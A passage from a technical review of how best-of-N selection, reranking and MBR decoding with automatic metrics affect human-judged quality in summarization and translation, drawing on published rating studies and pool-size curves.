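The best-documented of the reward models' other failures involves length. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked how often the reward models scored the edited version higher and how often a separate group of people preferred it. Overall, the 6.7B model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%, so the gap is between 10 and 14 points. When the edit made the summary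 longer, there was almost no gap.

Rewarding length is partly justified here, because the labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries. The trained models ended up writing to the maximum length allowed, and when OpenAI controlled for length, the preference rate of the 6.7B human-feedback model dropped from 70% to 65%. The reward model goes wrong when choosing between a good short summary and a worse long one, and a larger pool contains more long ones. The task's 48-token limit probably reduced the harm from this bias, which could do more harm on a task without such a limit.

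Some other faults look like the rare, overrated outputs in the previous section's worked example. The 6.7B model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3B model. The team also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The 1.3B model scored the padded version higher about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model did so about a quarter of the time. Both models handled cruder errors well. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the 6.7B model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

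The final reward models may also have benefited from the earlier model's mistakes. Their extra training data included thousands of comparisons with summaries that the earlier model had selected or rewarded, some of them from pools of 64 to 512 candidates. Their better results against ROUGE therefore came after a round of human correction, and a team that trains a reward model only on ordinary samples should expect weaker results.

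### Human studies of selected summaries since 2020

No known later study has had people judge summaries selected at several pool sizes, though one may exist. Researchers have mostly asked only whether the selected summary beats the generator's default output.

*SummaReranker* (2022) tested a reranker trained on several metrics at once. Three graduate students judged 50 summaries from each of three datasets for faithfulness to the source, and on average they chose the reranked summary more often than the top beam search output. *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (2022) ran a similar test on 50 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with separate questions about informativeness and factual consistency. Its three raters, also graduate students, strongly favoured the reranked summaries, but there were many ties, and the two summaries were identical in 7 of the 50 cases (4 of 50 in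 a second setting). Both tests compare reranking with no reranking, so they don't show how human preferences change as the pool grows.

*COLO* (2022) is closer to the 2020 contest because it compares metrics with one another. Two PhD students ranked five summaries for each of 30 news articles. The average rank (lower is better) was 2.90 for the reranker trained with BERTScore, which compares a summary with the reference by meaning more than by exact words. It was 3.35 for the reranker trained with ROUGE and 4.33 for the baseline. ROUGE was again the weaker target, but the gap to BERTScore is only about two standard errors, even if the two rankings of each article are treated as independent, which they are not.

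Some later systems select summaries specifically for factual consistency. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), crowd workers ranked five summaries for each of 50 news articles, with three workers per article. The five included the human reference, a summary selected by an MBR system, and summaries selected by systems built on FENICE and FIZZ, two automatic metrics that check whether the source supports a summary's claims. The workers compared selection rules rather than pool sizes, so their rankings can't show how a larger pool would affect factual accuracy.

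*Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (2022) varies the number of candidates, but that experiment had no human judges. As the pool grew, the reranked summaries scored higher on the metric the reranker was trained to maximize, while their scores barely changed on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence. The gap between the reranker and a perfect one also tended to widen. ROUGE matches people's choices poorly, so the nearly flat ROUGE-L scores are weak evidence that quality stopped improving.

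Another option is to reuse ratings that already exist. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast how much human-judged quality a given amount of selection will buy. Their data include SummEval, a public set of summaries that several people rated. The forecast at KL distance d is

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd,$$

where A measures how closely the metric follows the ratings and a negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. It predicts held-out ratings well up to d = 0.10, but best-of-2 is already at 0.19. Choi and colleagues worked out best-of-N for pools of 2 to 64 on rated summaries, translations and stories, and just 4 of the 2,101 results fell within that range. The method is useful for very gentle selection and can't yet locate a peak at any pool size that matters here.

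The labels that Stiennon and colleagues released may hold more than anyone has published from them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyses about 177,000 of these comparisons, with summaries from 81 sources that include best-of-N variants. It sorts the pairs by how the two sources are related, for example two samples from one model or two sizes of one model family, and not by pool size. The training portion alone contains these comparisons between a reference summary and the 1.3B generator's output, with selection by the earlier 1.3B reward model:

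| N | Comparisons with the reference | Standard error near a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1,335 | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 393 | 2.5 points |
| 64 | 52 | 6.9 points |
| 128 | 602 | 2.0 points |
| 256 | 307 | 2.9 points |
| 512 | 52 | 6.9 points |

These are enough to detect a large gain from 1 to 128 candidates, or a collapse by 256, but not a gentle peak. The release also has 582 comparisons directly between best-of-128 and best-of-256. The team measured 65.8% agreement between labelers and the final 1.3B version of its reward model. If the reward model were merely noisy at that level of agreement, the larger pool should win about 53% of these comparisons. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so even this direct test could not reliably distinguish a small gain from none.

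## Do professional translators see the gains that metrics report?

Most of the human evidence on translation comes from simpler experiments than the 2020 one on summaries. Researchers fix one pool size, select a translation for every source text, and ask people to judge it alongside the generator's default output from beam search or greedy decoding.

On a curve against N, the point at N = 1 is one random sample, which is usually worse than the default translation from greedy or beam search. A selected translation can therefore be much better than a typical candidate in its pool and still be worse than the default. When that happens, the pool wasn't worth generating, but quality may still have risen as candidates were added.

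### BLEURT and 1,000 samples

Freitag and colleagues ran MBR on 1,000 unrestricted samples per sentence and compared the translations it selected with those from beam search. Nine professional translators, four for English to German and five for German to English, marked errors under MQM with the surrounding document in view. The second column below shows how much the score on each selection metric rose on the English-to-German test set, measured against a human reference.

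| Selected by | Metric's own score, beam search → MBR | MQM, English to German | MQM, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 2.03 | 0.345 |
| BLEU | 34.2 → 34.8 | 1.86 | 0.323 |
| chrF | 62.5 → 64.1 | 2.14 | 0.380 |
| YiSi | 85.3 → 86.0 | 2.45 | 0.307 |
| BLEURT v0.1 | 26.8 → 50.0 | 1.57* | 0.302 |
| BLEURT v0.2 | 71.6 → 79.0 | 1.66* | 0.272 |
| Human translation | – | 0.39 | 0.447 |

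An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search (p = 0.001), and lower MQM is better. Each metric's score rose when MBR optimized for it, but the translators confirmed only some of the gains. With BLEURT v0.2, MQM fell by 0.37 points from English to German, or about one fewer major error per 14 segments. From German to English, it fell by a non-significant 0.07 points, or about one fewer minor error per 14 segments.

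Selecting by YiSi, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling, raised the YiSi score by 0.7 in English to German, but MQM worsened from 2.03 to 2.45. In German to English, the YiSi selections were slightly better than beam search. Selecting by chrF did worse than beam search in both directions. The paper marks only significant improvements, so it's unclear whether any of these losses are due to chance. The YiSi loss is a bit surprising because the YiSi selections shared most of their wording with the beam search output, with a BLEU overlap of 72, compared with 40 for BLEURT v0.2.

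Even where BLEURT correctly showed an improvement, it greatly overstated the size. BLEURT v0.2 scored the study's second professional human translation 4.0 points above beam search, and the MBR translations 7.4 points above it. Under MQM, however, the MBR translations had more than four times the error score of the human translation, and MBR closed less than a quarter of the gap between beam search and the human translation. The same check isn't possible for German to English, because the human translation there contained critical errors and had the worst score of all.

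BLEU dropped from 34.3 to 25.4 on the BLEURT v0.2 selections, even though the translators rated them significantly better. Relying on BLEU would have led the team to conclude that quality had fallen.

The improvement covered several kinds of error. In English to German, major errors from terms that didn't suit the context dropped from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward style from 66 to 46 and omissions from 18 to 7.

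An ablation varied the number of samples but scored the results only with BLEURT v0.2. On this metric, a random subset of 8 candidates was enough to beat beam search in English to German, and 13 in German to English. The team expected BLEURT scores to keep rising beyond 1,000 candidates. Nobody rated the translations selected from smaller pools, so most of the improvement that translators saw could have come from the first few dozen candidates or from the last few hundred. The upper part of the English-to-German BLEURT curve is a poor guide to this, because the curve passed the human translation's score at some point before 1,000 candidates.

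The same paper reports a clear failure of QE reranking in a cheaper evaluation, where three professionals rated English-to-German translations from 0 to 6. Beam search scored 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT v0.2 scored 4.67. Picking the best of 1,000 samples with COMET-QE scored 4.05 with the 2020 release and 3.44 with the 2021 release, although both releases rated their own selections above the human translation. QE reranking did worse partly because it lacks MBR's safeguard against poor samples.

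### Cleaner candidates and a tuned mixture

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* tested whether reranking works better with cleaner candidates. Its two large generators, for English into German and Russian, produced candidates with nucleus sampling, which excludes most of the poor text. Two small generators, for English into German and French, used beam search.

The paper plots COMET and BLEU against pool size for English to German. COMET generally rose with more candidates, but BLEU fell for the large generator. Professional translators rated translations from only one pool size per selection rule, 200 candidates for reranking and 50 for MBR.

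They judged four ways of selecting:

- **COMET-QE alone.** Best-of-200 with a single QE metric.
- **Tuned reranking.** Best-of-200 with a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the generator's own log-probability. The team chose the weights to maximize COMET on separate data.
- **MBR with COMET.** 50 candidates.
- **Two-stage.** Tuned reranking to make a shortlist, then MBR with COMET.

For the large generators, the study includes MQM annotations on a reversed scale, where higher is better. Each critical error subtracts 10 points, each major error 5 and each minor error 1. An asterisk marks an improvement over beam search that is significant at the 5% level.

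| | COMET, German | MQM, German | COMET, Russian | MQM, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580 | 95.66 | 0.536 | 79.78 |
| COMET-QE alone | 0.601 | 93.47 | 0.621 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.628 | 96.20 | 0.644 | 85.97* |
| MBR with COMET | 0.636 | 94.38 | 0.624 | 83.65 |
| Two-stage | 0.642 | 95.44 | 0.674 | 86.78* |
| Human translation | – | 97.04 | – | 99.30 |

COMET scores rose in every case. In German, only the tuned reranker had a better MQM score than beam search, and the difference was not significant. The paper's text also lists the two-stage method among the best in German, but in its table that method scores slightly worse than beam search. In Russian, where beam search made far more errors than in German, three of the four methods helped. The exception was again the method using COMET-QE alone, whose selections had 80 critical errors compared with 49 for beam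 search.

A separate evaluation covered all four generators, with 300 sentences per language pair and ratings from 1 to 5. Translations selected by COMET-QE alone were rated below beam search output for every generator, although the gap for the small German generator was only 0.01. The largest drop was in Russian, from 3.62 to 3.25. BLEURT, which was not used in that selection, rose in all four cases. BLEU fell in all four, but it also fell in German under tuned reranking, where the ratings went up slightly. So neither metric reliably matched the direction of the human ratings.

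The small generators benefited more from the other methods. Tuned reranking raised their ratings from 3.68 to 3.90 in German and from 3.92 to 4.05 in French, and both gains were significant. The large German generator's rating rose from 4.28 to 4.33.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *RMBR*, used much smaller pools. They took 30 beam search candidates for each of 500 German sentences and had three annotators rank four English translations. They don't say whether the annotators were professionals. The annotators judged the MBR choice with COMET better in 28.1% of its comparisons, compared with 12.9% for MBR with BLEURT, 12.5% for MBR with BLEU and 12.0% for ordinary beam search. These rates average 16%, but would average 50% without ties. If a tie counted as a win for neither side, about two thirds of the comparisons were ties.

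MBR with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 16.2 to 22.0, a large gain that the annotators barely noticed. That fits poorly with Freitag and colleagues' result, but the BLEURT versions, candidates and pool sizes all differed between the two studies. The annotators didn't judge the paper's main proposal, which adds other scores to the MBR average. The evidence that this method improves on beam search, and that larger beams help it, therefore comes only from automatic metrics.

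### Gemini and 128 samples

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the test with a large language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 candidates per source by epsilon sampling, picked a winner with each of many metrics, and scored every set of winners with every metric. The table shows a sample of the results, averaged over 14 language pairs. MetricX and CometKiwi are the 2023 versions, and lower MetricX scores are better. XCOMET is a later relative of COMET.

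| Selected by | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 1.16 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | **0.66** | 0.56 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | **0.35** | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 0.87 | **89.9** | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 0.94 | 86.6 | **85.5** | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
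| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 84.7 | 79.3 | **87.4** | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 0.99 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | **82.3** | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 1.13 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | **58.6** |

The best score in each column comes from selecting with that same metric. Selection also improves scores on related metrics. For example, selecting with MetricX-QE cuts the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.90. Selecting with MetricX raises scores on the less closely related XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL by several points, but it lowers COMET-22 and BLEURT slightly and chrF a lot. Whether MetricX selection appears to improve translations therefore depends on the evaluation metric.

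For the human evaluation, the researchers sampled 400 source segments from each of six language pairs. The same rater marked all translations of a given source under MQM, so a strict rater penalized all the systems alike. In the table below, lower scores are better, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding, whether better or worse. The last column is a combination of metrics, explained further down.

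| | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Best-of-128 with MetricX-QE | Average rank, several metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77* | 1.27* |
| English to German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.15* | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.75* |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
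| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60* | 1.31* |

The MetricX error score had dropped by more than half, but the raters found no improvement at all. Selection by MetricX-QE made the translations significantly worse. (The MetricX scores cover 14 language pairs and the human scores only six of them. The overall human scores are also a little lower than the plain average of the six rows, so the pairs presumably don't have equal weight.)

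MetricX-QE's overall loss of 0.25 points has a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a standard error of 0.08 to 0.10. If the MetricX comparison is about as noisy, its loss of 0.07 points is compatible with anything from a gain of about 0.1 to a loss of about 0.25. MetricX could therefore still bring a small average gain, but not one as large as the 0.37 points that BLEURT v0.2 brought in English to German.

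The results also vary widely by language pair. Chinese to English went from 2.56 with greedy decoding to 3.15 with MetricX, about one extra major error in every 8 or 9 segments. On the other five pairs, the two methods were practically equal, with simple averages of 1.39 each, and Hindi improved with MetricX. The overall MetricX deficit therefore comes from Chinese to English. For MetricX-QE, Malayalam contributed most to the deficit, but the remaining pairs still averaged worse than greedy decoding.

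Other single metrics did no better overall. Translations chosen with XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL, which were tested only in German and Chinese because of the budget, scored worse than greedy decoding in both languages. COMET-22 was slightly better in German and slightly worse in Chinese. Metrics built for particular regions didn't help much either. The QE version of AfriCOMET was significantly worse in Swahili, and IndicCOMET was significantly worse in Malayalam.

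### More accuracy errors

MQM categories show what changed. The overall scores split into three parts:

| Type of error | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX-QE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Other (style, terminology, local conventions) | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In the translations selected with MetricX, style and terminology improved by 0.13 points, but the error score for accuracy rose by 0.18. Accuracy got worse in five of the six language pairs, although by only 0.01 in Swahili, and stayed the same in Hindi. The largest change was in Chinese to English, where accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57, while fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and other errors from 0.42 to 0.30.

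Kovacs and colleagues give an example from a Chinese shopping review in which a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, but in slightly clumsy English. MBR with MetricX chose a smooth sentence that wrongly says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this sentence 10 error points for accuracy, but MetricX gave it an error score of 0.26, better than the 0.66 for the greedy translation.

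The researchers suggest that single-metric selection used to help mainly by improving fluency and style, but modern language models already write fluently, so the accuracy losses now outweigh this smaller benefit. They also point out that MetricX does not use the source text. If many of the 128 samples contain the same fluent mistake, those samples serve as stand-in references that support it.

This second explanation can't be complete, because MetricX-QE takes the source as input and doesn't compare candidates with each other, yet its selections had even more accuracy errors. There is also some evidence that such metrics don't generally favour fluency over accuracy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) looked at pairs of translation systems where one was more accurate and the other more fluent. MetricX-24 in QE mode ranked the more accurate system higher in 66% of these pairs, and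 in 70% with a more balanced set of systems. But this result is for a later version of the metric, and it compares whole systems rather than candidates from one pool. A metric can rank systems mostly by accuracy and still give its highest score to an unusual candidate with a fluent mistake.

Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the losses either. The German and Chinese test sets include speech transcripts, social media posts and product reviews, which are less common than news in the metrics' training data. But in English to German, translations chosen with MetricX were worse than greedy decoding only on news (3.47 compared with 1.95) and slightly better on the other three kinds of text. This is the reverse of what the researchers expected, though the subsets are small and the pattern may be noise.

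### Averaging ranks over several metrics

The method that worked ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 on each metric and picks the one with the lowest average rank. A translation ranked 0, 60 and 75 by three metrics averages 45 and loses to one ranked 10, 12 and 20, which averages 14. A candidate that only one metric overrates therefore has little chance of winning.

The best-scoring version averaged ten metrics, including MetricX, BLEURT, COMET-22, BLEU and chrF, plus the regional metrics for African and Indian languages. The team chose these metrics because their licences allow commercial use, not because they were the most accurate. The overall MQM score improved from 1.52 to 1.27 (p < 0.001). These selections had a MetricX error score of 1.09, much worse than the 0.66 from selecting with MetricX alone, even though the raters clearly preferred them.

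Variety among the metrics seems to matter more than their number or the procedure. Dropping BLEU, chrF and the other overlap metrics barely changed the score, which was 1.28. A two-step method that used QE metrics to cut the pool to 32 candidates, then ran MBR with several learned metrics, scored 1.27 with less computation. A similar two-step method using only MetricX-QE and MetricX scored 1.53, practically the same as greedy decoding. Those two metrics are closely related and probably share most of their mistakes.

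The average-rank method made little difference for Chinese to English, where it scored 2.49 compared with 2.56 for greedy decoding, but it avoided the drop in quality that MetricX caused there. Most of the method's overall gain came from style and terminology errors, which dropped by 0.15, while accuracy errors dropped by 0.10.

Kovacs and colleagues also checked whether a metric they hadn't tested with human raters might have done better. They correlated each metric's scores with the MQM scores of the rated translations, and among the untested metrics only XCOMET-XL looked more promising than MetricX. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect, because the rated translations are mostly winners rather than ordinary candidates. Another reason for caution is that MetricX, as a utility for MBR, matched the raters best on Chinese to English, the language pair where selecting with it did the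 most harm. Its rank correlation with MQM was 0.29 there, compared with 0.09 to 0.21 in the other pairs.

### Why the results differ

MBR with one learned metric helped significantly in one study and not at all in a later one. Almost everything else about the two experiments differed too:

| | Freitag and colleagues | Kovacs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Translation model, 375 million parameters | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
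| Default output | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
| Selection metric | BLEURT | MetricX, XCOMET-XXL, COMET-22 |
| Candidates | 1,000 unrestricted samples | 128 epsilon samples |
| Test texts | News, 2021 | Mixed, 2023, and FLORES-200 |

Kovacs and colleagues think the stronger generator is the most likely reason. Gemini's greedy translations had a better overall MQM score than the professional reference translations (1.52 compared with 1.80), whereas the older model's scored much worse than the references in English to German. (They write that Gemini beat the references in every language pair, but in Chinese to English the references scored slightly better.) The results in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* also fit this explanation, since the small generators gained more than the large German one.

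Averaging ranks over several metrics found much better translations in the same pools where MetricX failed, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the failure. A weaker generator doesn't reliably help either. In a controlled comparison of generator sizes, Freitag and colleagues found the opposite effect: with the smaller model, MBR with BLEURT made the translations worse than beam search.

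The choice of metric could matter just as much. BLEURT v0.2's developers gave it extra training on artificial examples, including randomly paired sentences, to help it recognize the very bad translations that turn up in large pools. Kovacs and colleagues did not have people rate their BLEURT selections, and the earlier study predates MetricX, so it is unknown whether BLEURT would have helped Gemini.

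Pool size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. If too much selection were the problem, the study with 1,000 candidates should have had the worse result. The sampling method probably isn't the main cause either, since Kovacs and colleagues took their epsilon sampling from a 2023 study by Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes in which people preferred MBR output to greedy decoding.

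No study has varied the generator, default output, metric and sampling method one at a time and collected human ratings at each step. A useful first experiment would have translators rate translations selected with BLEURT and with MetricX from the same candidate pools, once with an older generator and once with a newer one.

The studies agree much more closely on best-of-N with a single QE metric. Selecting with COMET-QE did worse than beam search, whether the candidates came from unrestricted or nucleus sampling, and selecting with MetricX-QE did worse than greedy decoding with Gemini. Some individual languages were exceptions, such as Swahili, which had a small gain, but none of the three studies found an overall gain. The combinations did better in both 2022 and 2024, since the tuned reranker also combines several scores.

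### Work from 2025 and 2026

There is little newer human evidence. The next section covers the ratings that Tan and colleagues collected, and two papers from 2026 report other kinds of evidence.

*GRRM* (2026) trains a reward model to choose between translations, tests it on pools of four, and evaluates the choices with BLEURT and a language model judge. Beam search stayed competitive on BLEURT for generators that don't reason before translating, but the judge consistently gave the reward model's choices higher scores. The paper interprets the higher judge scores as a sign of better alignment with human preferences. That inference needs support from human ratings, because in the Gemini results XCOMET also gave higher scores to translations that people rated no better or worse.

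*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that its contrastive reranking method correlates much better with human judgements than standard quality-aware decoding does. The higher correlation is encouraging, but a metric can correlate comparatively well with the raters and still select worse translations than greedy decoding, as happened in Chinese to English.

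## At what pool size do translation gains slow down?

Most of the improvement in automatic metric scores from best-of-N translation comes from the first 8 to 32 candidates, though some scores are still rising slowly at 1,024. It is unknown whether gains in human-judged quality slow down in the same way, because the only known human ratings along such a curve cover just the smallest and largest pools.

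### Qwen2.5 from 1 to 1,024 candidates

The most complete curves come from Tan and colleagues, who ran best-of-N with Qwen2.5 generators of 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. CometKiwi-22 was the selection metric, and the pool doubled in size from 1 to 1,024. The texts came from the WMT24 test sets in six high-resource directions: English into Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and Japanese into Chinese. (A seventh direction, English to Icelandic, went badly wrong in large pools, as the next section describes.)

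To limit metric interference, the team scored the selected translations with metrics that compare them with a human reference. Averaged over the six directions, scores from COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX and Remedy (a newer metric trained on human preferences) were still rising at 1,024 candidates. BLEU and ChrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

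The 3B generator's English-to-Chinese results show how early the gains come. MetricX scores are negated here, so higher is better in every row.

| Metric | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 1,024 | Share of the gain by N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | 62.55 | 65.25 | 65.82 | 83% |
| MetricX | −3.50 | −2.84 | −2.58 | 72% |
| XCOMET | 70.94 | 74.72 | 77.70 | 56% |
| ChrF++ | 26.3 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 82% |
| BLEU | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 100% |

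Increasing the pool from 1 to 8 candidates raised XCOMET by 3.8 points, or 0.54 per added candidate. Increasing it from 8 to 1,024 raised XCOMET by another 3.0 points, or 0.003 per added candidate. The 7B, 14B and 72B generators show a similar pattern. By N = 8, they had achieved 83 to 89% of their total gain on Remedy, 67 to 73% on MetricX and 60 to 72% on XCOMET.

Ordinary noise in the selection metric would produce a gentler slowdown than this. In the earlier example of a noisy metric, best-of-8 achieves 44% of the quality gain of best-of-1,024. The difference may have a harmless explanation, such as evaluation metrics being close to their ceilings or large pools containing many near-identical translations. A more worrying possibility is that CometKiwi is good at separating bad candidates from decent ones but poor at ranking the best few. XCOMET gained the most after N = 8, but it is also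 the most closely related to CometKiwi of the three neural metrics in the table, so some of its late rise may be metric interference.

The decline in BLEU doesn't show whether quality fell either. In the MBR experiment by Freitag and colleagues, BLEU dropped nine points on translations that professionals rated as better.

Gains on whole documents also come early. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* reports that reranking with SLIDE, its best learned metric, raised BLEURT by 2.00 points with two candidates, which is 39% of the 5.09-point gain with 32.

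### Ratings at two pool sizes

Tan and colleagues also had four bilingual annotators rate English-to-Japanese translations under ESA, with 50 segments for each generator size. The annotators rated a single sample (N = 1) and the translation selected from 1,024 candidates.

| Generator | Mean, N = 1 | Mean, N = 1,024 | Gain in mean | Median, N = 1 | Median, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 | 46.62 | 62.50 |
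| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 | 50.00 | 70.38 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 | 64.12 | 73.50 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 | 69.50 | 73.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 | 74.38 | 78.50 |

Every generator improved, and the weaker ones improved most. Human reference translations had a mean score of 73.49 and a median of 75.15. The 72B generator's selected translations scored about a point above the references, but that gap is too small to mean much with 50 segments.

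The paper gives no standard errors. If the gain has a standard deviation of 20 points across segments, its average over 50 segments has a standard error of 2.8 points. On that assumption, the gains of the three smaller generators are well beyond what chance would likely produce, while those of the 32B and 72B generators are around two standard errors.

So quality is very unlikely to be lower with 1,024 candidates than with 1 for the small generators, and fairly unlikely for the large ones. It could still peak somewhere in between. In the earlier worked example where the metric overrates a few average outputs, ratings at only those two pool sizes would show a sizable gain, but not that quality had roughly halved since N = 128.

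Finding a peak would require ratings at intermediate sizes such as 8, 32 and 128, and many more segments. With the same assumed spread, detecting a two-point drop at two standard errors takes about 400 segments. Tan and colleagues planned to add other pool sizes to the final version of their paper. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in 2026, and it is unclear whether the extra ratings have appeared.

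The translation at N = 1 is a random sample (drawn at temperature 1.0 from the top 95% of the probability at each step), so part of the gain only recovers quality lost to sampling. This may be why the ratings look so much better than those in the MQM studies, where best-of-N with a single QE metric did worse than the generator's default output. The published ratings don't include Qwen2.5's greedy translations, so we can't tell whether best-of-1,024 beats them.

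Wu and colleagues collected human judgements at smaller pool sizes, but mostly for sequential pools. On automatic metrics, the gains from selection were beginning to level off at 30 candidates, their largest pool. Annotators compared Qwen3-32B's first translation with its second attempt, and then with the translation that CometKiwi-XL scored highest among 30 successive attempts. Averaged over five target languages, they preferred the later translation on accuracy, fluency and style both times, and by a wider margin with the pool of 30. These two comparisons don't isolate the effect of pool size, because the second attempt involved no selection. In a third comparison, between the winners from 30 sequential and 30 independent candidates, annotators preferred the sequential winner on fluency and style and the independent winner on accuracy.

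### A larger pool or a larger generator?

In the ESA table, a larger pool only partly makes up for a smaller generator. Across the ten pairings of a smaller generator at N = 1,024 with a larger one at N = 1, the smaller generator has the higher mean in seven and the higher median in only four. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that small generators at N = 1,024 consistently outperformed larger ones at N = 1. The 3B generator at N = 1,024 has a higher mean than single samples from the 7B and 14B generators, but its mean is well below those of the 32B and 72B.

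The team found that larger generators usually scored higher on automatic metrics for the same number of operations. The exception was the 14B generator, which with about 8 candidates roughly matched or slightly exceeded the 72B generator's single sample on several neural metrics, using slightly fewer operations.

That cost looks odd at first, since eight 14B outputs should need more computation than one 72B output. The saving comes from the shared prompt. Using the cost formula from the first section and leaving out the scoring, best-of-8 with the 14B generator is cheaper when

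$$14\,(P + 8T) < 72\,(P + T),$$

which holds if the prompt is longer than about 0.7 times the output. A prompt that contains instructions and the source text will usually meet this condition. With 16 candidates, the prompt would have to be about 2.6 times as long as the output.

Memory is the stronger argument for the smaller generator, whose weights take up about 28 GB. The paper lists 114 GB for the 72B generator, but 72 billion parameters at two bytes each come to 144 GB.

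Annotators did not rate the 14B generator's translations at N = 8. At N = 1,024, their mean human score was 69.84, barely above the 69.42 for a single sample from the 72B model. If human scores keep rising up to N = 1,024, best-of-8 could match the 72B sample in Japanese only if it achieved about 96% of the gain from best-of-1,024. In the Chinese results, best-of-8 achieved 67 to 86% of the best-of-1,024 gain as measured by neural metrics.

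### Combining candidates

Another way to get more from a small pool is to combine parts of different candidates into a new translation. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2024) presents a method for this called QE-fusion. It starts from the candidate with the best quality estimation (QE) score and finds the passages where the other candidates differ from it. At each passage, it tries the alternatives, scores the resulting sentences with CometKiwi, and keeps the best few before moving to the next.

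One of their examples is a headline about a fire at a French chemical plant. The first candidate has the wrong preposition ("in" instead of "at") but the right verb, "extinguished". Another has the right preposition but the wrong verb, "cleared". Choosing either candidate by reranking leaves one mistake, whereas fusion can combine the correct parts of both.

Most of the published scores are for pools of five. For English to German with the Tower-7B generator, BLEURT was 73.1 for greedy decoding, 75.2 for QE reranking and 75.7 for QE-fusion. With the weaker Llama2-7B, the scores were 67.1, 71.0 and 72.0. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis report that QE-fusion stayed ahead of the other methods on automatic metrics at pool sizes from 5 to 200, and that its running time grew linearly with pool size.

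Fusion also makes N a poor measure of how widely a system searches. If five candidates differ in six places, with three versions of each place, they can be combined into 729 sentences. The method doesn't score all of them, but it can return a sentence that the generator never produced, and did so in over half of cases. A small pool may therefore not protect against outputs that the selection metric overrates.

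### When does a single sentence stop gaining?

Average gains can slow as the pool grows either because every sentence gains less or because more sentences have stopped gaining. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring gains separately for each sentence. They translated 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German, generating 1,024 candidates for each sentence with three Qwen3 models and TowerPlus-2B, a small model specialized for translation. They drew smaller random pools from the 1,024 and selected a translation from each pool, either by MBR with COMET-22 or by reranking with CometKiwi-22.

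Let $Q_i(n)$ be the average COMET-22 score of the translation selected for sentence i from n candidates, measured against a human reference. The study defines three quantities:

- **Total gain** is the improvement from one candidate to the full pool, $G_i = Q_i(1024) - Q_i(1)$.
- **Marginal gain** is the improvement from adding b candidates to a pool of n, $\Delta_i(n, b) = Q_i(n+b) - Q_i(n)$.
- **The saturation point** is the smallest pool that reaches a given share of the total gain, here 95%:

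$$N_i = \min\{\,n : Q_i(n) \ge Q_i(1) + 0.95\,G_i\,\}.$$

Suppose a sentence scores 0.70 with one candidate and 0.80 with 1,024, a total gain of 0.10. The sentence saturates at the first pool size where its score reaches 0.795.

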